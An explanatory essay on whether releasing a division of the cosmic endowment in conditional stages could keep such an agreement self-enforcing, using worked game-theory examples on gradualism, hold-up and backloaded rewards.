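# Withholding part of the universe's resources to keep a division agreement in force

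## What is the proposal, and what problem is it meant to solve?

The cosmic endowment is all the matter and energy that a civilisation starting from Earth could ever reach and use. It is limited because the universe is expanding and the most distant galaxies recede too fast for any ship to catch them. One rough estimate puts it at 20 billion times the ordinary matter in the Milky Way, or about two and a half galaxies for every person now alive.

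Some people who expect advanced AI to open up space in the coming decades want states or individuals to agree on how to divide its resources before anyone can take them all. A few of them would distribute only part of the resources at first and release the rest in stages, over centuries or much longer. They propose this mostly for reasons of fairness and caution, but staging might also help keep the agreement in force. If each later release went only to parties that had complied so far, everyone would have a reason to keep complying, even with no government above them to punish violations.

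### Why divide the endowment by agreement

The obvious alternative to a division agreement is a race. *A nightwatchman on every probe* (2026), from Forethought, a research organisation that studies the transition to advanced AI, describes a free-for-all in which settlers own whatever they can grab and defend. Each then has an incentive to use up resources launching more and faster probes to arrive first. According to the essay, nobody knows how much this would waste, but in the worst case it could consume much of what the settlers were racing for.

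Forethought's *Should We Lock in Post-AGI Agreements Under Uncertainty?* (2026) also makes a bargaining argument, using a numerical example. Suppose the United States and China each see an even chance of gaining a decisive strategic advantage, a lead big enough to take everything. Each controls 10 units of resources today, and the winner would end up with 10,000 and the loser with 1. Suppose each side also cares about the order of magnitude of its holdings, so that a rise from 10 units to 100 matters as much as a rise from 100 to 1,000. Each side would then value the gamble the same as a guaranteed 100 units (the square root of 10,000 × 1), whereas an equal split would guarantee it 5,000.

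By the same arithmetic, a side that puts its chance of winning above roughly 92% prefers the gamble to an equal split. The joint gain from any deal also shrinks as a leader emerges, so there is reason to agree early. This argument depends heavily on the assumption about preferences, because a power that valued each extra unit as much as the last would value the even gamble and the equal split almost equally.

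Others defend division as a way for people with incompatible values to coexist. In the discussion under *AI 2040 Plan A* on the Alignment Forum, one reader objected to giving large parts of the universe to religious fundamentalists. Another answered that the likely alternative was an all-out war of ideas over the whole future, and that agreements to live and let live had ended earlier wars over religion.

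Not everyone accepts that division is the right aim. Commenting on *Should we make grand deals about post-AGI outcomes?*, the Effective Altruism Forum post in which finm (2026) presented the Forethought paper, OscarD argued that two rival camps in space would bring threats, war and wasteful competition. He preferred that the United States and China jointly build a single superintelligence, an AI far more capable than any human, that would give weight to the values of both. This would also remove the enforcement problem, since there would be no second party to cheat, but it would require far more trust at the outset than a division does, because each side must hand over everything at once. A more basic dispute is whether property rights would survive the arrival of superintelligence at all. Replying to *On owning galaxies*, which is part of that dispute, one commenter granted that their survival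 is not obvious but defended it as one scenario among many.

### Why there may be nobody to enforce it

Courts and police enforce contracts within a country, but no comparable authority enforces agreements between great powers. These states rely on reputation and sanctions, which Forethought considers too weak here because a state that could win everything by breaking the agreement would have little to fear from the loser's disapproval. Arms control gives some idea of how long such agreements last. The precedents in Scott Alexander's *Introducing Plan A* (2026) are the START treaties between the United States and Russia, which held for a few decades before their suspension in 2023 and expiry in 2026, and the nuclear agreement with Iran, which barely lasted two years. A division of the cosmic endowment would have to hold for far longer.

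Once settlement begins, distance makes the agreement even harder to enforce. Forethought's essay considers an aggressor that conquers an occupied galaxy. Parties in neighbouring galaxies might need millions of years to learn of the conquest and prepare a response, and each would rather strengthen its own defences than spend resources on a punitive expedition. The essay concludes that enforcement must be local, and proposes an AI enforcer aboard every probe. If that proves impossible, or if the parties cannot agree on who designs the enforcer, the agreement will hold only if keeping it is in the parties' own interests.

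### The staged releases published in 2026

The most explicit timetable comes from the AI Futures Project's *AI 2040*, a scenario by Thomas Larsen, Daniel Kokotajlo and four co-authors in which the United States and China jointly delay superintelligence until 2040. The scenario is a recommendation, not a prediction. It discusses space in an epilogue and a supplement on space governance. According to *Introducing Plan A*, the team took this material out of the main text because they feared that discussing auctions for galaxies would put off policymakers in Washington.

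A critical reply to the plan, published later in 2026, reports that the supplement tentatively suggests releasing 10% of the resources at once, the same amount after 100 years and again after 1,000 years, with more releases to follow. If the pattern continues, each later wait is ten times as long as the one before, which affects how much a distant share can deter anyone today. The reply doesn't give the AI Futures Project's reasons for the schedule, and it takes up the idea of staged releases for separate reasons.

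The author objects to lock-in. In the epilogue, people receive claims on space and may sell them, so people who were wealthy before human-level AI arrived could buy up galaxies and keep them for good. The author compares this to Russia's voucher privatisation in the 1990s, when ordinary citizens sold their shares in state companies cheaply and control passed to a small group. This matters to the author because usable energy ultimately limits how long a mind can run, so somebody with a thousand galaxies could live roughly a thousand times as long as somebody with one. A final division would also push people to grab as much as they could beforehand, compromising on safety if necessary.

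The reply therefore suggests allocating everything within the first 1,000 light-years now and leaving each later shell, also 1,000 light-years thick, to some future competition or civic process. This holds back far more than the ten-per-cent schedule does, because the initial sphere covers only a small part of the Milky Way and the next two shells have seven and nineteen times its volume. The author wants to keep the distribution open and also to let later rounds correct mistakes made in earlier ones, which a single handout would not allow.

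Readers immediately objected that if later rounds give shares to individuals, someone could collect many shares by cloning themselves or raising large numbers of loyal offspring. The author replied that clones should count as one person. The author also accepts that people who use their first share to enhance their abilities would have an edge in later contests, and calls for an adjustment to keep those contests fair.

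Other works make similar but less definite proposals. Forethought's *How to Make the Future Better* recommends delaying decisions about space and making new global arrangements explicitly temporary. *A night-watchman ASI as a first step toward a great future* would have a peacekeeping AI block early claims and "unlock" parts of space over time, though its author has no worked-out scheme for doing so. Its argument is about consent. If England had traded its part of Canada for the rest of the Milky Way in 1700, nobody would honour the treaty today, because the signatories did not speak for later generations and had no idea what they were giving away.

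### From a timetable to a condition

All of these schemes set when or by what process resources become available, but none penalises misconduct in the meantime. A party that seized its neighbour's share in the first century would still be eligible for the next release.

Conditional staging adds the rule that a party that breaks its commitments forfeits what it would have received later. Nobody appears to have published such a rule for space. The closest thing in *AI 2040* is a prize. According to the reply, the epilogue reserves 10% of resources for people who behaved altruistically. This rewards conduct before the division, and nobody loses a share they were already due. The reply's author doubts that even the prize would work, expecting people to hoard or to game the test.

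Two of the mechanisms in Forethought's paper on early deals come closer to this proposal. In the first, called iterative growth, two powers expand in proportion to each other, and each retaliates if the other grows too fast or reaches for more than its share. Cooperation can last if each side can observe the other's strength, no single act of cheating can be decisive, and both care enough about the future. A conditional release of resources would need much the same conditions, but a side that cheated would lose its claim on the shared reserve rather than face the other side's forces.

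Under the other mechanism, staged renegotiation, the first agreement covers only resources likely to be useful within about 20 years, and the parties commit to negotiating the rest near the end of that term. The Antarctic Treaty of 1959 had a comparable provision for review after 30 years, which may have helped make it acceptable to states that did not know what Antarctica was worth. Forethought acknowledges that whoever is stronger when the term ends can dictate the new terms, so both sides may race to become stronger as the date approaches. A conditional scheme could avoid some of this by fixing future shares in advance, so the parties would only have to settle at each stage whether they had kept the agreement.

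### The terms, in a family example

A brother and sister inherit £10,000 in an account that pays out only when both of them sign. They agree to sign once a year for five years, starting today, and each will take £1,000 every time. The sum is too small to be worth a lawsuit, so neither can rely on a court to enforce the agreement.

Each yearly payment of £2,000 is a *tranche*, a portion of the resources released to the parties at one stage. The £8,000 left after the first payment is the *remainder*, the resources not yet released to anyone. A *breach* is any violation of the agreed division. The sister would commit one by taking her brother's £1,000 from his desk or by forging his signature to empty the account.

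Suppose she takes the £1,000 from the desk, and her brother refuses ever to sign again. She forfeits four payments of £1,000, but she has to wait for those, and money later is worth less to her than money now. The *discount factor*, written δ, is a number between 0 and 1 that measures how much less. If £1,000 next year is worth £900 to her today, δ is 0.9, and the four payments are together worth

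1,000 × (0.9 + 0.9² + 0.9³ + 0.9⁴) ≈ £3,095.

A cousin might also offer her £200 a year over the same four years for her claim on the frozen account. This would be her *outside option*, which is what a party can get by leaving the agreement. The breach would then cost her £800 a year, worth about £2,476 today. This is still well above the £1,000 she would gain, so she leaves the desk alone. If the same holds for her brother, and for both of them at every later stage, they have a *self-enforcing agreement*, one that each party keeps without an outside enforcer because keeping it leaves them better off than breaking it.

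The example is simpler than the case of space would be. The bank keeps the remainder out of reach, the theft is discovered at once, and £1,000 does not make the sister strong enough to rob the bank. Her outside option is also easy to state. A commenter on *A night-watchman ASI as a first step toward a great future* observed that this is not so for unclaimed space. War is the last resort that shapes bargaining between states today, so if war is banned, something else must take its place. On Earth, existing property could serve as the fallback, but there is none in space.

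### Three ways in which staging could help

Staging could protect the siblings' agreement in three ways, and evidence for one of them is not evidence for the others.

Paying out in small steps limits what anyone can lose at once. If the account had paid out in full on the first day, the sister could have taken £5,000 from the desk, and her brother would have had nothing left to withhold. With yearly payments, he risks £1,000 at a time. A fixed timetable with no conditions gives the same protection, as long as the remaining money really is out of reach.

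Deferred rewards help deter a breach, provided they are paid only if the agreement is kept. On a fixed timetable, the sister would keep the stolen money and collect her next payment as well. The strength of the deterrent also depends on patience. If she valued £1,000 next year at only £400 today, the forfeited payments, less what the cousin would pay, would be worth about £520, and she would gain by stealing. For shares of space that fall due in a thousand years or more, the deterrent depends heavily on how patient the parties are.

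Early stages can also help the brother judge whether he can trust his sister. At the start, he may not know how much she values the future or whether she would steal regardless of the consequences, and he can learn something about both from a year of good conduct. This evidence is limited, because someone who plans to break a large promise has good reason to keep a small one first. It also helps him only if he can act on it, by refusing to sign or by asking for smaller payments. A schedule that releases each tranche regardless of what has happened would not make him safer.

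## Why can an agreement carried out in small steps hold when one large step would fail?

In *The Strategy of Conflict* (first published in 1960), Schelling (1980) describes two people who would each give a million dollars to the Red Cross if the other did too. If one pays first, the other may be tempted to keep his money. Both can foresee this, so neither pays. Schelling suggests that they split the million into a long series of small contributions. Each can then test the other's good faith "for a small price", and neither ever has more than one small contribution at risk.

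Suppose, for illustration, that two donors each agree to give the Red Cross $1 million, and that each values every dollar it receives at 60 cents, whoever sent it. Giving a dollar alone then costs a donor 40 cents, while a dollar from each leaves both 20 cents better off. If each pays in one go, the donor who moves second ends up $200,000 better off if he pays and $600,000 better off if he doesn't, in which case the first donor loses $400,000. Now suppose they alternate payments of $10,000 and stop for good at the first default. If the second donor cheats in the first round, he saves $4,000 but forfeits the $2,000 he would have gained in each of the other 99 rounds, and the first donor loses only $4,000.

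The arrangement is weak at the end because nothing follows the hundredth payment, so neither donor has a selfish reason to make it. If both know this, neither has a selfish reason to make the ninety-ninth, and the same reasoning applies to every earlier payment. Economists later built mathematical models that avoid this problem in several ways, most often by leaving the number of steps open.

Schelling applies the same tactic to threats. A government that threatens to end all foreign aid over some misuse of funds may not be believed, because ending the aid would hurt both sides. A threat to answer each small misuse with a small cut is more credible, and the recipient learns from the first few cuts that more will follow. This works only if both the offence and the punishment can be divided into small steps. If only the offence can, the offender has the advantage, since he can proceed in steps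 too small to justify the one large response available. A division of space whose only penalty was to close the remainder for ever would have this weakness, because a party could encroach on its neighbour one star system at a time. A threat to withhold part of the next tranche, in proportion to the offence, would be more believable.

In the Red Cross example, money already donated is out of both donors' reach, so a late default puts only the latest payment at risk. In a division, however, someone can steal the shares already handed over. If the brother in the earlier example leaves every payment in his desk, by the fourth year his sister can steal £4,000 and lose only one further payment of £1,000. Small steps cap his losses only if he can spend or secure each payment before the next one arrives.

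### Paying for a shared project

Much of the formal theory deals with people who contribute to a shared project. In *Joint Projects without Commitment*, Admati and Perry (1991) study two partners who take turns contributing toward completing a project. The partners have no enforceable contract and cannot recover their contributions. Admati and Perry exclude bluffs by looking for a *subgame-perfect equilibrium*, a pair of strategies in which every move serves the mover's own interest at the time, even after someone has defaulted. On the game's only equilibrium path, the partners contribute in small steps, and they may leave a project unfinished even though it is worth more to them jointly than it costs.

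*Joint Projects with Commitments to the Final Step* (Samejima, 2020) restates a simpler version, published by Compte and Jehiel in 2003, that shows how this happens. Suppose two farmers want a bridge that costs £100,000 and is worth £60,000 to the first and £70,000 to the second. Each has a discount factor of 0.9 per stage. Once only £70,000 remains to be paid, the second farmer will just be willing to pay it, because earlier payments cannot be recovered and she knows that the first farmer would never pay that much. The first farmer therefore pays £30,000 and the second pays the rest.

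If the bridge costs £125,000 instead, the first farmer has to put in £55,000 before the second will finish the job. The first farmer would get the bridge one stage later, and £60,000 one stage later is worth only £54,000 to him now. He refuses, and they never build the bridge, even though it would be worth £130,000 to them together.

In the £100,000 case the farmers make two large payments, so joint projects do not always proceed in small steps. Samejima reports that Compte and Jehiel traced the small steps in Admati and Perry's game to the assumptions that the cost of a contribution rises faster than its size and that both partners value the project equally.

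The partners can avoid this waste if they can commit to paying. In Admati and Perry's "subscription game", they make pledges and pay only when the pledges cover the full cost, and the outcome is efficient. Samejima shows that a much weaker commitment can be enough. If the first farmer can bind himself to pay the last £55,000 once that sum would complete the bridge, the second pays her £70,000 and they build it. When only one partner can make such a promise, that partner also captures the whole gain. But the parties to a division of space may have no way to make their promises binding.

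None of this fits a division well. A party can use each tranche as it arrives, so a division that breaks down halfway has still delivered something, whereas half a bridge is useless. The parties also contribute by refraining from seizing more, rather than by paying for the resources they receive.

### Contributions that are useful at once

A model by Marx and Matthews (2000) comes closer, because every contribution brings an immediate benefit. In each round, several people simultaneously decide how much to add to a common fund, and no one can withdraw money later. Each person gains a fixed fraction of every unit in the fund, up to a target, and may also receive a bonus when the fund reaches that target. The Red Cross example is the two-person case with a fraction of 60 cents per dollar and no bonus.

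For two people who contribute equally, with no bonus and no last round, Lockwood and Thomas (1999), in *Gradualism and Irreversibility*, work out the best equilibrium at any given degree of patience. In this equilibrium, each donor is exactly indifferent in every round between paying and stopping. A donor who skips a payment of x dollars saves 0.4x. If she pays, she will face another round in which paying and stopping are equally good, so all she gains by keeping the arrangement alive is her partner's next payment, y, which is worth 0.6y to her one round later. The two sides balance when

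0.4x = δ × 0.6y.

With δ at 0.9, each payment has to be about 74% of the one before. The donors start with about $259,000 each and continue with $192,000, $142,000 and so on. After five rounds they have given 78% of the million. The payments never end, so the backward reasoning has no last payment to start from. Because of the delay, each donor gains about $156,000 instead of the $200,000 they would gain by paying everything at once.

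By the same equation, the scheme breaks down if δ is two-thirds or lower, because each payment then has to be at least as large as the previous one. No finite sum can supply such a series for ever, so neither donor pays anything. Lockwood and Thomas prove that the total can approach the target when δ is above two-thirds, and that neither donor contributes in any equilibrium when it is at or below that level.

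In the Red Cross example, each pair of dollars creates a surplus of 40 cents, and the donors keep giving because they fear losing later surpluses. Dividing a fixed stock creates no surplus by itself, because whatever one party seizes the other loses. The parties therefore need some other reason for restraint, such as avoiding the damage from racing and fighting, or valuing a secure half of the stock much more than an even chance of all of it. If neither reason is strong, they have too little reason to continue, however small the steps are.

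### Why irreversibility forces small steps

Lockwood and Thomas also treat a more general case, in which two parties each choose a level of cooperation in every period. A higher level benefits the other party but makes the one who chooses it worse off, and a party can raise its level but never lower it. Both observe everything that has happened, and both discount the future at the same rate. Lockwood and Thomas say that their main results extend easily to more than two parties.

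The ban on lowering cooperation protects each party, because nobody can take back what they have already given, but it also removes the usual punishment for cheating, which is to withdraw cooperation. In an ordinary repeated game, where withdrawal is possible, sufficiently patient parties can cooperate fully from the start. If they cannot withdraw, the only punishment left is to refuse further increases. A party that had already cooperated fully would have nothing left to refuse, so its partner could hold back without penalty. Cooperation therefore has to rise gradually, and it never reaches the full level in finite time.

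Even in small steps, cooperation may not approach the full level. Lockwood and Thomas give nuclear disarmament as one example, to which the numbers here are added as an illustration. Suppose each country's benefit from its rival's disarmament is proportional to the fraction of the arsenal that the rival scraps. A country values its last weapons most, so its own cost rises with each weapon it scraps, until the last one is worth as much to it as that weapon's removal is to the rival. Complete disarmament would then be best for the two countries together. According to the theorem, disarmament stalls where a country's cost of a further step, divided by its benefit from an equal step by its rival, equals the discount factor, δ. If δ is 0.9, each side stops after scrapping 90% of its weapons.

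When both sides take another step near the full level, each gives up almost as much as it gains. A side that skips its own step still keeps everything it would have given up. Eventually the remaining gains are too small to outweigh that saving. The donors in the Red Cross example avoid this problem because each pair of dollars is worth as much as the one before, up to the target.

The shortfall can be small. In another of the paper's applications, two firms in a shrunken market gradually scrap excess factories. With a discount factor of 0.9, they end up with about 2.6% more capacity than would maximise their joint profit. The gap closes as the parties become more patient.

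How far this applies to space depends on which acts are irreversible. Two powers that dismantled the fleets they could use to seize the remainder would be playing something like this game. A party that leaves its neighbour's galaxy alone is not, because its restraint is reversible and it could still attack after a thousand years. As long as the victim can retaliate, such restraint resembles the ordinary repeated game, in which patient parties need no small steps. Releasing a tranche is irreversible, because nobody can return it to the remainder once the recipient has used it up. This is a reason to stage the releases, even though the restraint they are meant to secure begins in full on the first day.

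Lockwood and Thomas then ask what happens if each party can lower its cooperation by a small percentage every period. A cheat can take back a little of what he gave, but his victim can respond by withdrawing more and more. The second effect is stronger, so the parties can sustain more cooperation than when they cannot lower it at all. If this carries over to a division, terms that let the other parties reclaim part of an earlier tranche would make the agreement more stable, provided the holder could not refuse to return it.

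### Concessions that improve the other side's fallback

The models so far assume that a party who leaves merely stops cooperating. In *Gradualism in Bargaining and Contribution Games*, Compte and Jehiel (2004) study negotiations in which either side can walk out at any time, and the payoffs from walking out depend on the offers already made. They assume that a concession raises the other side's payoff from walking out, and that walking out leaves the two sides with less in total than a settlement would. Under these assumptions, concessions have to be gradual.

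Suppose two heirs are dividing £100,000. If either walks out, an arbitrator splits the difference between their latest offers, and each pays £5,000 in fees. Before anyone has made an offer, arbitration would leave each with £45,000, so both prefer an equal settlement at £50,000. If one heir then offers the other £30,000 and gets no offer in return, the arbitrator would award the other heir that £30,000 plus half of the remaining £70,000. That would leave her £60,000 after fees, so she walks out. If the opening offer had been £10,000, walking out would have left her exactly £50,000, the same as the equal settlement, and she would have had no reason to leave. In this example, neither heir can safely get more than £10,000 ahead of the other in concessions. If the fees were only £1,000 each, the limit would be £2,000.

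This example is closer to a division of space than the bridge or the Red Cross is, because the heirs are splitting a fixed amount and whatever one gives up strengthens the other. If one power gave up a large region before its rival had given up anything, the rival could get more if talks failed. Steps can be sizeable when fighting would destroy a great deal, as war between equals does. But a party that expected to take the rest while losing almost nothing would have little reason to keep to the agreement after even a tiny concession, so territory that makes its owner stronger is a particular danger.

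Compte and Jehiel explain why parties negotiate slowly, but their theorem does not show that a settlement will last once the parties have reached it.

### Releasing instalments to someone who could refuse to pay

Economists call it a hold-up problem when one party has to hand over something valuable and trust the recipient to reciprocate. *A solution to the hold-up problem involving gradual investment* (Pitchford and Snyder, 2004) examines an extreme version, in which a seller spends money on something that benefits a buyer, and the buyer can enjoy the benefit without paying. No court can verify the spending or the benefit. If the seller invested everything first, the buyer would pay nothing, so the seller never invests.

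Pitchford and Snyder divide the investment into instalments. The seller invests a little, the buyer sees it and reimburses her, and they repeat this until an outside event ends the relationship, which has a fixed probability of happening after each instalment. If either defaults, they stop for good. The buyer pays as long as the future instalments are worth more to him than the sum he could keep by refusing.

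In their numerical example, the buyer's benefit is twice the square root of the total invested, and the relationship has a 10% chance of ending after each instalment. The ideal investment is 1, which yields a net gain of 1. The first instalment is about 0.20, and by their formula the next four are roughly 0.11, 0.08, 0.05 and 0.04. The first instalment alone secures 70% of the ideal net gain, and the first five secure 91%. Even if the relationship happened never to end, total investment would level off at 0.81, so here too the parties stop short of the efficient level. As the chance of an accidental break falls towards zero, the outcome approaches the ideal.

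The instalments shrink because the buyer has less to lose by defaulting as the investment proceeds. Early on, he would lose nearly all of it, so the seller can trust him with a large instalment. Later, less remains to come, so she can safely trust him only with a smaller one. The parties must also never know which instalment is the last. Pitchford and Snyder see a practical counterpart in staged contracts that let a party end the process after any stage. American governments use these for building work, including passenger rail in Atlanta and housing renovation in Baltimore.

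Of these models, this one is closest to a custodian who releases tranches to a party that could misbehave after receiving them. In both cases the total is limited, so withholding the remainder becomes a weaker threat with every release. But the seller has her own reason to stop, because she loses money on every unpaid instalment, whereas a custodian who distributes a common stock may lose nothing by giving the next tranche to a cheat.

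Pitchford and Snyder contrast their result with a model of venture capital in which an investor also pays in stages to protect himself from an entrepreneur. His payments build up collateral that he can claim if the entrepreneur defaults, so his bargaining position improves over time. The best plan has a finite number of instalments, which eventually grow. A division of space would resemble this model only if each release left the other parties better able to recover what they were owed. If each release instead strengthens the recipient, even Pitchford and Snyder's shrinking instalments may be too large, because their result assumes that a defaulting buyer gains only the unpaid instalment.

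### Small steps as a test of partners

In all these models, the parties know each other's motives, but small steps can also help when they don't. Schelling recommends negotiating minor issues first so that each side can show that it understands the long-term value of good faith. According to a research summary on Grantome, a database of grants, low early stakes may also lead an untrustworthy party to cheat while little is at risk. Its examples are arms reductions and troop withdrawals, where countries usually begin with a few issues and gradually add more.

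*Starting small and renegotiation* (Watson, 1999) models two partners, each unsure of the other's type, who jointly choose how much is at stake in their relationship over time and separately decide whether to cooperate or betray. In the equilibrium Watson studies, the partners start small. He shows that this is the only equilibrium selected by a strong condition on renegotiation, which concerns whether the partners would later agree to change their plan.

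In a 2002 companion paper, *Starting Small and Commitment*, Watson studies the most efficient equilibria without that condition. The partners again generally start small and raise the stakes, but trustworthy and untrustworthy types separate quickly. Two trustworthy partners can cooperate successfully however pessimistic they are at the start.

This is an encouraging result for rivals with little trust in each other, but the test exposes an impostor only if he is too impatient to wait for higher stakes. Suppose cooperation earns each partner an amount equal to the stake at every stage, and a single betrayal earns 20 times the current stake and ends the relationship. To a partner with a discount factor of 0.9, cooperating for ever at a constant stake is worth 10 times the stake, so he is certain to betray at some point. He betrays now, not one stage later, if

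20 × (stake now) > (stake now) + 0.9 × 20 × (stake next time).

This holds only if the stakes grow by less than about 5.6% a stage. If the partners begin with 1% of the full amount and raise it by 5.5% each time, they need 86 stages to reach the whole. An impostor with a discount factor of 0.99 is far harder to expose, because he will wait if the stakes grow by more than about 1% a stage, however much he stands to gain. At that rate, reaching the full amount would take over 450 stages. Longer gaps between stages would make him lose more by waiting, but they would also make later tranches worth less to an honest party.

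Renegotiation makes it harder to sort reliable partners from impostors. Once a partner has passed an early test, both sides may want to skip the remaining small steps, and an impostor who expects this has more reason to pass. This may be why the sorting is slower in the equilibrium that Watson singles out in his 1999 paper. For a division, this is a reason to fix the sizes of later tranches in advance and not to speed up releases as a reward for good behaviour.

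*Starting small to communicate* (2020) reaches a similar conclusion about exchanges of information. One party advises another without knowing how far their interests conflict. If the conflict could be large, only equilibria with rising stakes survive among those the paper considers. This might apply to powers deciding how much to tell each other about their settlements or technology, but advice, unlike resources, is not a share of a fixed stock, and the adviser does not lose it by giving it.

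Partners in Watson's theory can choose any stakes, while a division has only one stock to release. The theory also seems to call for the opposite schedule to Pitchford and Snyder's, since Watson's stakes grow and their instalments shrink. The two are compatible if the stake is everything a betrayal could capture. If earlier instalments can still be stolen, that total grows even as new instalments get smaller. With equal tenths, as in the *AI 2040* supplement, the second release would double the holdings at risk, which is a steep rise for an early test.

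The test also assumes that whoever passes it will still be in charge when the stakes are high. In Watson's models, a partner's type doesn't change. But a state that keeps an agreement for a century does so under several generations of leaders, and its record is weak evidence of how the government that receives a tranche in the year 3000 will behave.

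## How much must be held back, and what happens at the last tranche?

Small steps limit what a party can lose at once, but they deter a breach only while the party tempted to cheat still has enough to gain from the remaining steps. Economists use the term *backloading* for placing a party's rewards late in an agreement, so that the party has more to lose by breaking it. They have studied the idea in cases of officials who might take bribes, employees who might shirk, and governments that might seize a foreign company's output.

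### Why late rewards deter

Becker and Stigler (1974), in *Law Enforcement, Malfeasance, and Compensation of Enforcers*, propose that one way a government can keep its officials honest is to pay them more than they could earn elsewhere and dismiss anyone it catches. In Olken's (2017) *Corruption Lecture*, an official deciding whether to take a bribe would be left with only the wage he could earn elsewhere if the government detected it.

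Suppose a customs officer serves for two years and could earn £30,000 a year elsewhere. Each year he can take a £10,000 bribe, with an even chance of being caught. If caught, he loses the bribe and his job. In the second year he has no future wages to lose, so keeping him honest takes a salary of £40,000. In the first year, dismissal would also lose him the second year's extra £10,000, so with a discount factor of 0.9 a salary of £31,000 is enough.

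Nearly all the extra pay therefore comes at the end. The government can recover the cost of that pay by charging an entrance fee, here £10,000, which works like a bond that the officer earns back through honest service. The second year's premium also has to come after that year's chance to take a bribe, because an officer paid in advance could take the bribe and lose nothing.

Lazear's 1979 model applies similar reasoning to whole careers. Workers earn less than they produce when they are young and more when they are old, so a worker dismissed for shirking loses the higher pay that comes later. As *Age Discrimination Laws and Labor Market Efficiency* explains, such contracts need a fixed retirement age, because people who earn more than they produce do not want to leave. Employers are also tempted to save money by dismissing older workers before paying them what they were promised. Laws against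 age discrimination can prevent this and make the promise more believable, even though they also forbid compulsory retirement.

The evidence for Lazear's explanation is mixed. *A test of Lazear's mandatory retirement model* (Stern and Todd, 2000) used survey data on older American men. Firms with pension schemes also tended to have compulsory retirement, consistent with the model, but the estimates contradicted its prediction about how compulsory retirement relates to early retirement. *Employee Crime and the Monitoring Puzzle* examines why firms don't rely on deferred pay alone but also spend so much on monitoring workers, when a large enough forfeit should make this unnecessary. The paper cites a conservative 1988 estimate that employee theft cost American businesses $15 billion to $25 billion a year. Similarly, a large remainder would probably not remove the need for inspection in space.

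Foreign investment is the closest of these cases to an agreement between states. According to a 1990 working paper by Thomas and Worrall, 76 developing countries forced at least 1,535 foreign firms to give up ownership between 1960 and 1976. The published version, *Foreign Direct Investment and the Risk of Expropriation* (Thomas and Worrall, 1994), models a company that invests in a country every year. The country can seize the whole year's output, but the company will then never invest again. In the company's best plan, investment starts low and rises over time, and the country receives its payments late.

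A simplified version with no uncertainty shows why. Suppose an investment of £x million yields £2√x million within the year, so that £1 million is the most profitable amount. With a discount factor of 0.9, the company does best by investing about £410,000 in the first year, then £510,000, £630,000, £770,000 and £950,000, before reaching £1 million in the sixth. The country gets nothing for four years, about £150,000 in the fifth, and £200,000 a year from then on. As these payments draw closer, they become worth more to the country, so the company can trust it with more output.

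Companies have staged real investments for similar reasons. Imperial Oil cancelled a tar-sands project in Canada in 1981 and later resumed it in six stages. Thomas and Worrall quote an executive who said the company wanted to make sure "the incentives are still there".

Ray (2002), in *The Time Structure of Self-Enforcing Agreements*, generalises these results. A principal, who can commit to the current agreement, deals repeatedly with an agent, who can break it. Both discount the future enough for the agent's temptation to break the agreement to matter. Ray proves that every efficient self-enforcing agreement reaches the continuation that is best for the agent after a finite number of periods. In Ray's employment example, the worker's hours increase at first, while his pay only makes up for his effort. Later he receives the full value of what he produces.

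How long the first phase lasts depends on who had the bargaining power at the start. If the agent had all of it, he gets the best terms immediately and nothing is backloaded. Late rewards are therefore a way to keep an agent from cheating while someone else takes much of the early gain, and an agreement between equals may not need them.

Two more papers relax Ray's assumptions. In Martimort, Semenov and Stole (2015), the seller knows its own costs but the buyer doesn't, so a high-cost seller may plan to sell a lot at a high price early on and then disappear. They find that delaying payments and raising volumes over time prevents this, and that the restrictions can end once the relationship is mature. Thomas and Worrall (2010), in *Dynamic Relational Contracts with Credit Constraints*, let both sides invest and seize part of the joint benefit. The relationship still settles into a stable pattern,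 with both investments either at the efficient level or below it.

All these relationships produce something new each year, so their future can remain at least as valuable as their present. But a division distributes a fixed stock, so each release leaves less to deter a breach.

### A model with two parties

This illustrative model leaves out much that would matter in space. Two parties have equal shares in a stock of resources. At each stage, a custodian (whoever controls access to the remainder) releases a fraction *a* of what is left and gives half to each party. Either party can seize the other's half of the current tranche. If one does, everyone finds out at once, and that party receives nothing afterwards.

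Call a party's half of the current tranche 1. Its half of the next tranche will be smaller by a factor of 1 − a and will arrive one stage later, so it is worth δ(1 − a) now. Write *q* for this product. The tranche after that is worth q², the next q³, and so on. A breach gains the party 1 and forfeits all of these, so the deterrence condition, that the loss must at least equal the gain, is

q + q² + q³ + … = q/(1 − q) ≥ 1.

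This holds when q is at least one half, which gives

δ(1 − a) ≥ 1/2, or a ≤ 1 − 1/(2δ).

The table lists the highest release rate that satisfies the condition. Its last column compares what the whole plan is worth to a party with what an immediate equal split would be worth if the parties could trust each other to respect it.

| Discount factor per stage (δ) | Highest workable release rate (a) | Value compared with an immediate split |
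|---|---|---|
| 0.99 | 49% | 99% |
| 0.9 | 44% | 89% |
| 0.8 | 37.5% | 75% |
| 0.7 | 29% | 57% |
| 0.6 | 17% | 33% |
| 0.5 or less | none | – |

Even very patient parties must hold back at least half of the remainder at every stage. Moderately impatient parties must hold back much more, and they lose most of the resources' value by waiting. At a discount factor of 0.5, no release rate works. A smaller tranche would tempt the parties less, but it would also make the later tranches smaller.

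The discount factor depends on how far apart the stages are. For a party that discounts the future at 1% a year, a factor of 0.9 corresponds to stages about ten years apart, and 0.6 to stages about fifty years apart. To satisfy the condition, the gap between stages must be shorter than the time in which a reward loses half its value. That time is 69 years for this party and 693 years for one that discounts at 0.1% a year.

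Even if a party cares equally about all times, it should discount later tranches by 3% a year if it thinks there is a 3% chance each year that the agreement will collapse for unrelated reasons. Its limit would then be 23 years. The record of arms-control treaties doesn't suggest that 3% is too high.

Holding everything back at first and starting releases later would not help. In the model, the only thing to seize is the tranche itself, so postponing a tranche also postpones the temptation to seize it. The customs officer is different because he faces a temptation every year whether or not the government has paid him, so delaying his pay makes him safer to employ.

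### More parties and milder penalties

With more than two parties, the highest release rate depends much less on the number of signatories than on how many of them a single party could rob at once. If one of three equal parties can seize what both others receive at a given stage, it gains twice its own share, and the highest release rate at δ = 0.9 falls from the two-party figure of 44% to 26%. With ten parties, if one can rob all the others, the rate falls to zero. If the breaker can rob only one neighbour of equal size, the two-party figures still apply.

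A milder penalty also slows the releases. If a party that breaks the agreement loses only half of the resources it was still due to receive, the limit for two parties at δ = 0.9 is again 26%. But a partial penalty has the advantage that the offender still has something to lose.

If a first breach excludes a party from the whole remainder, the threat deters that breach as strongly as possible but cannot deter any later one. The United States learned this from the Hickenlooper Amendment, a law of the early 1960s that required the president to suspend aid to countries that seized American property without proper compensation. Thomas and Worrall recount that the government invoked it only once, in 1963, against Sri Lanka, which had nationalised the petrol distribution facilities of American oil companies. Since Sri Lanka had already lost its aid, it went on to nationalise virtually all the others.

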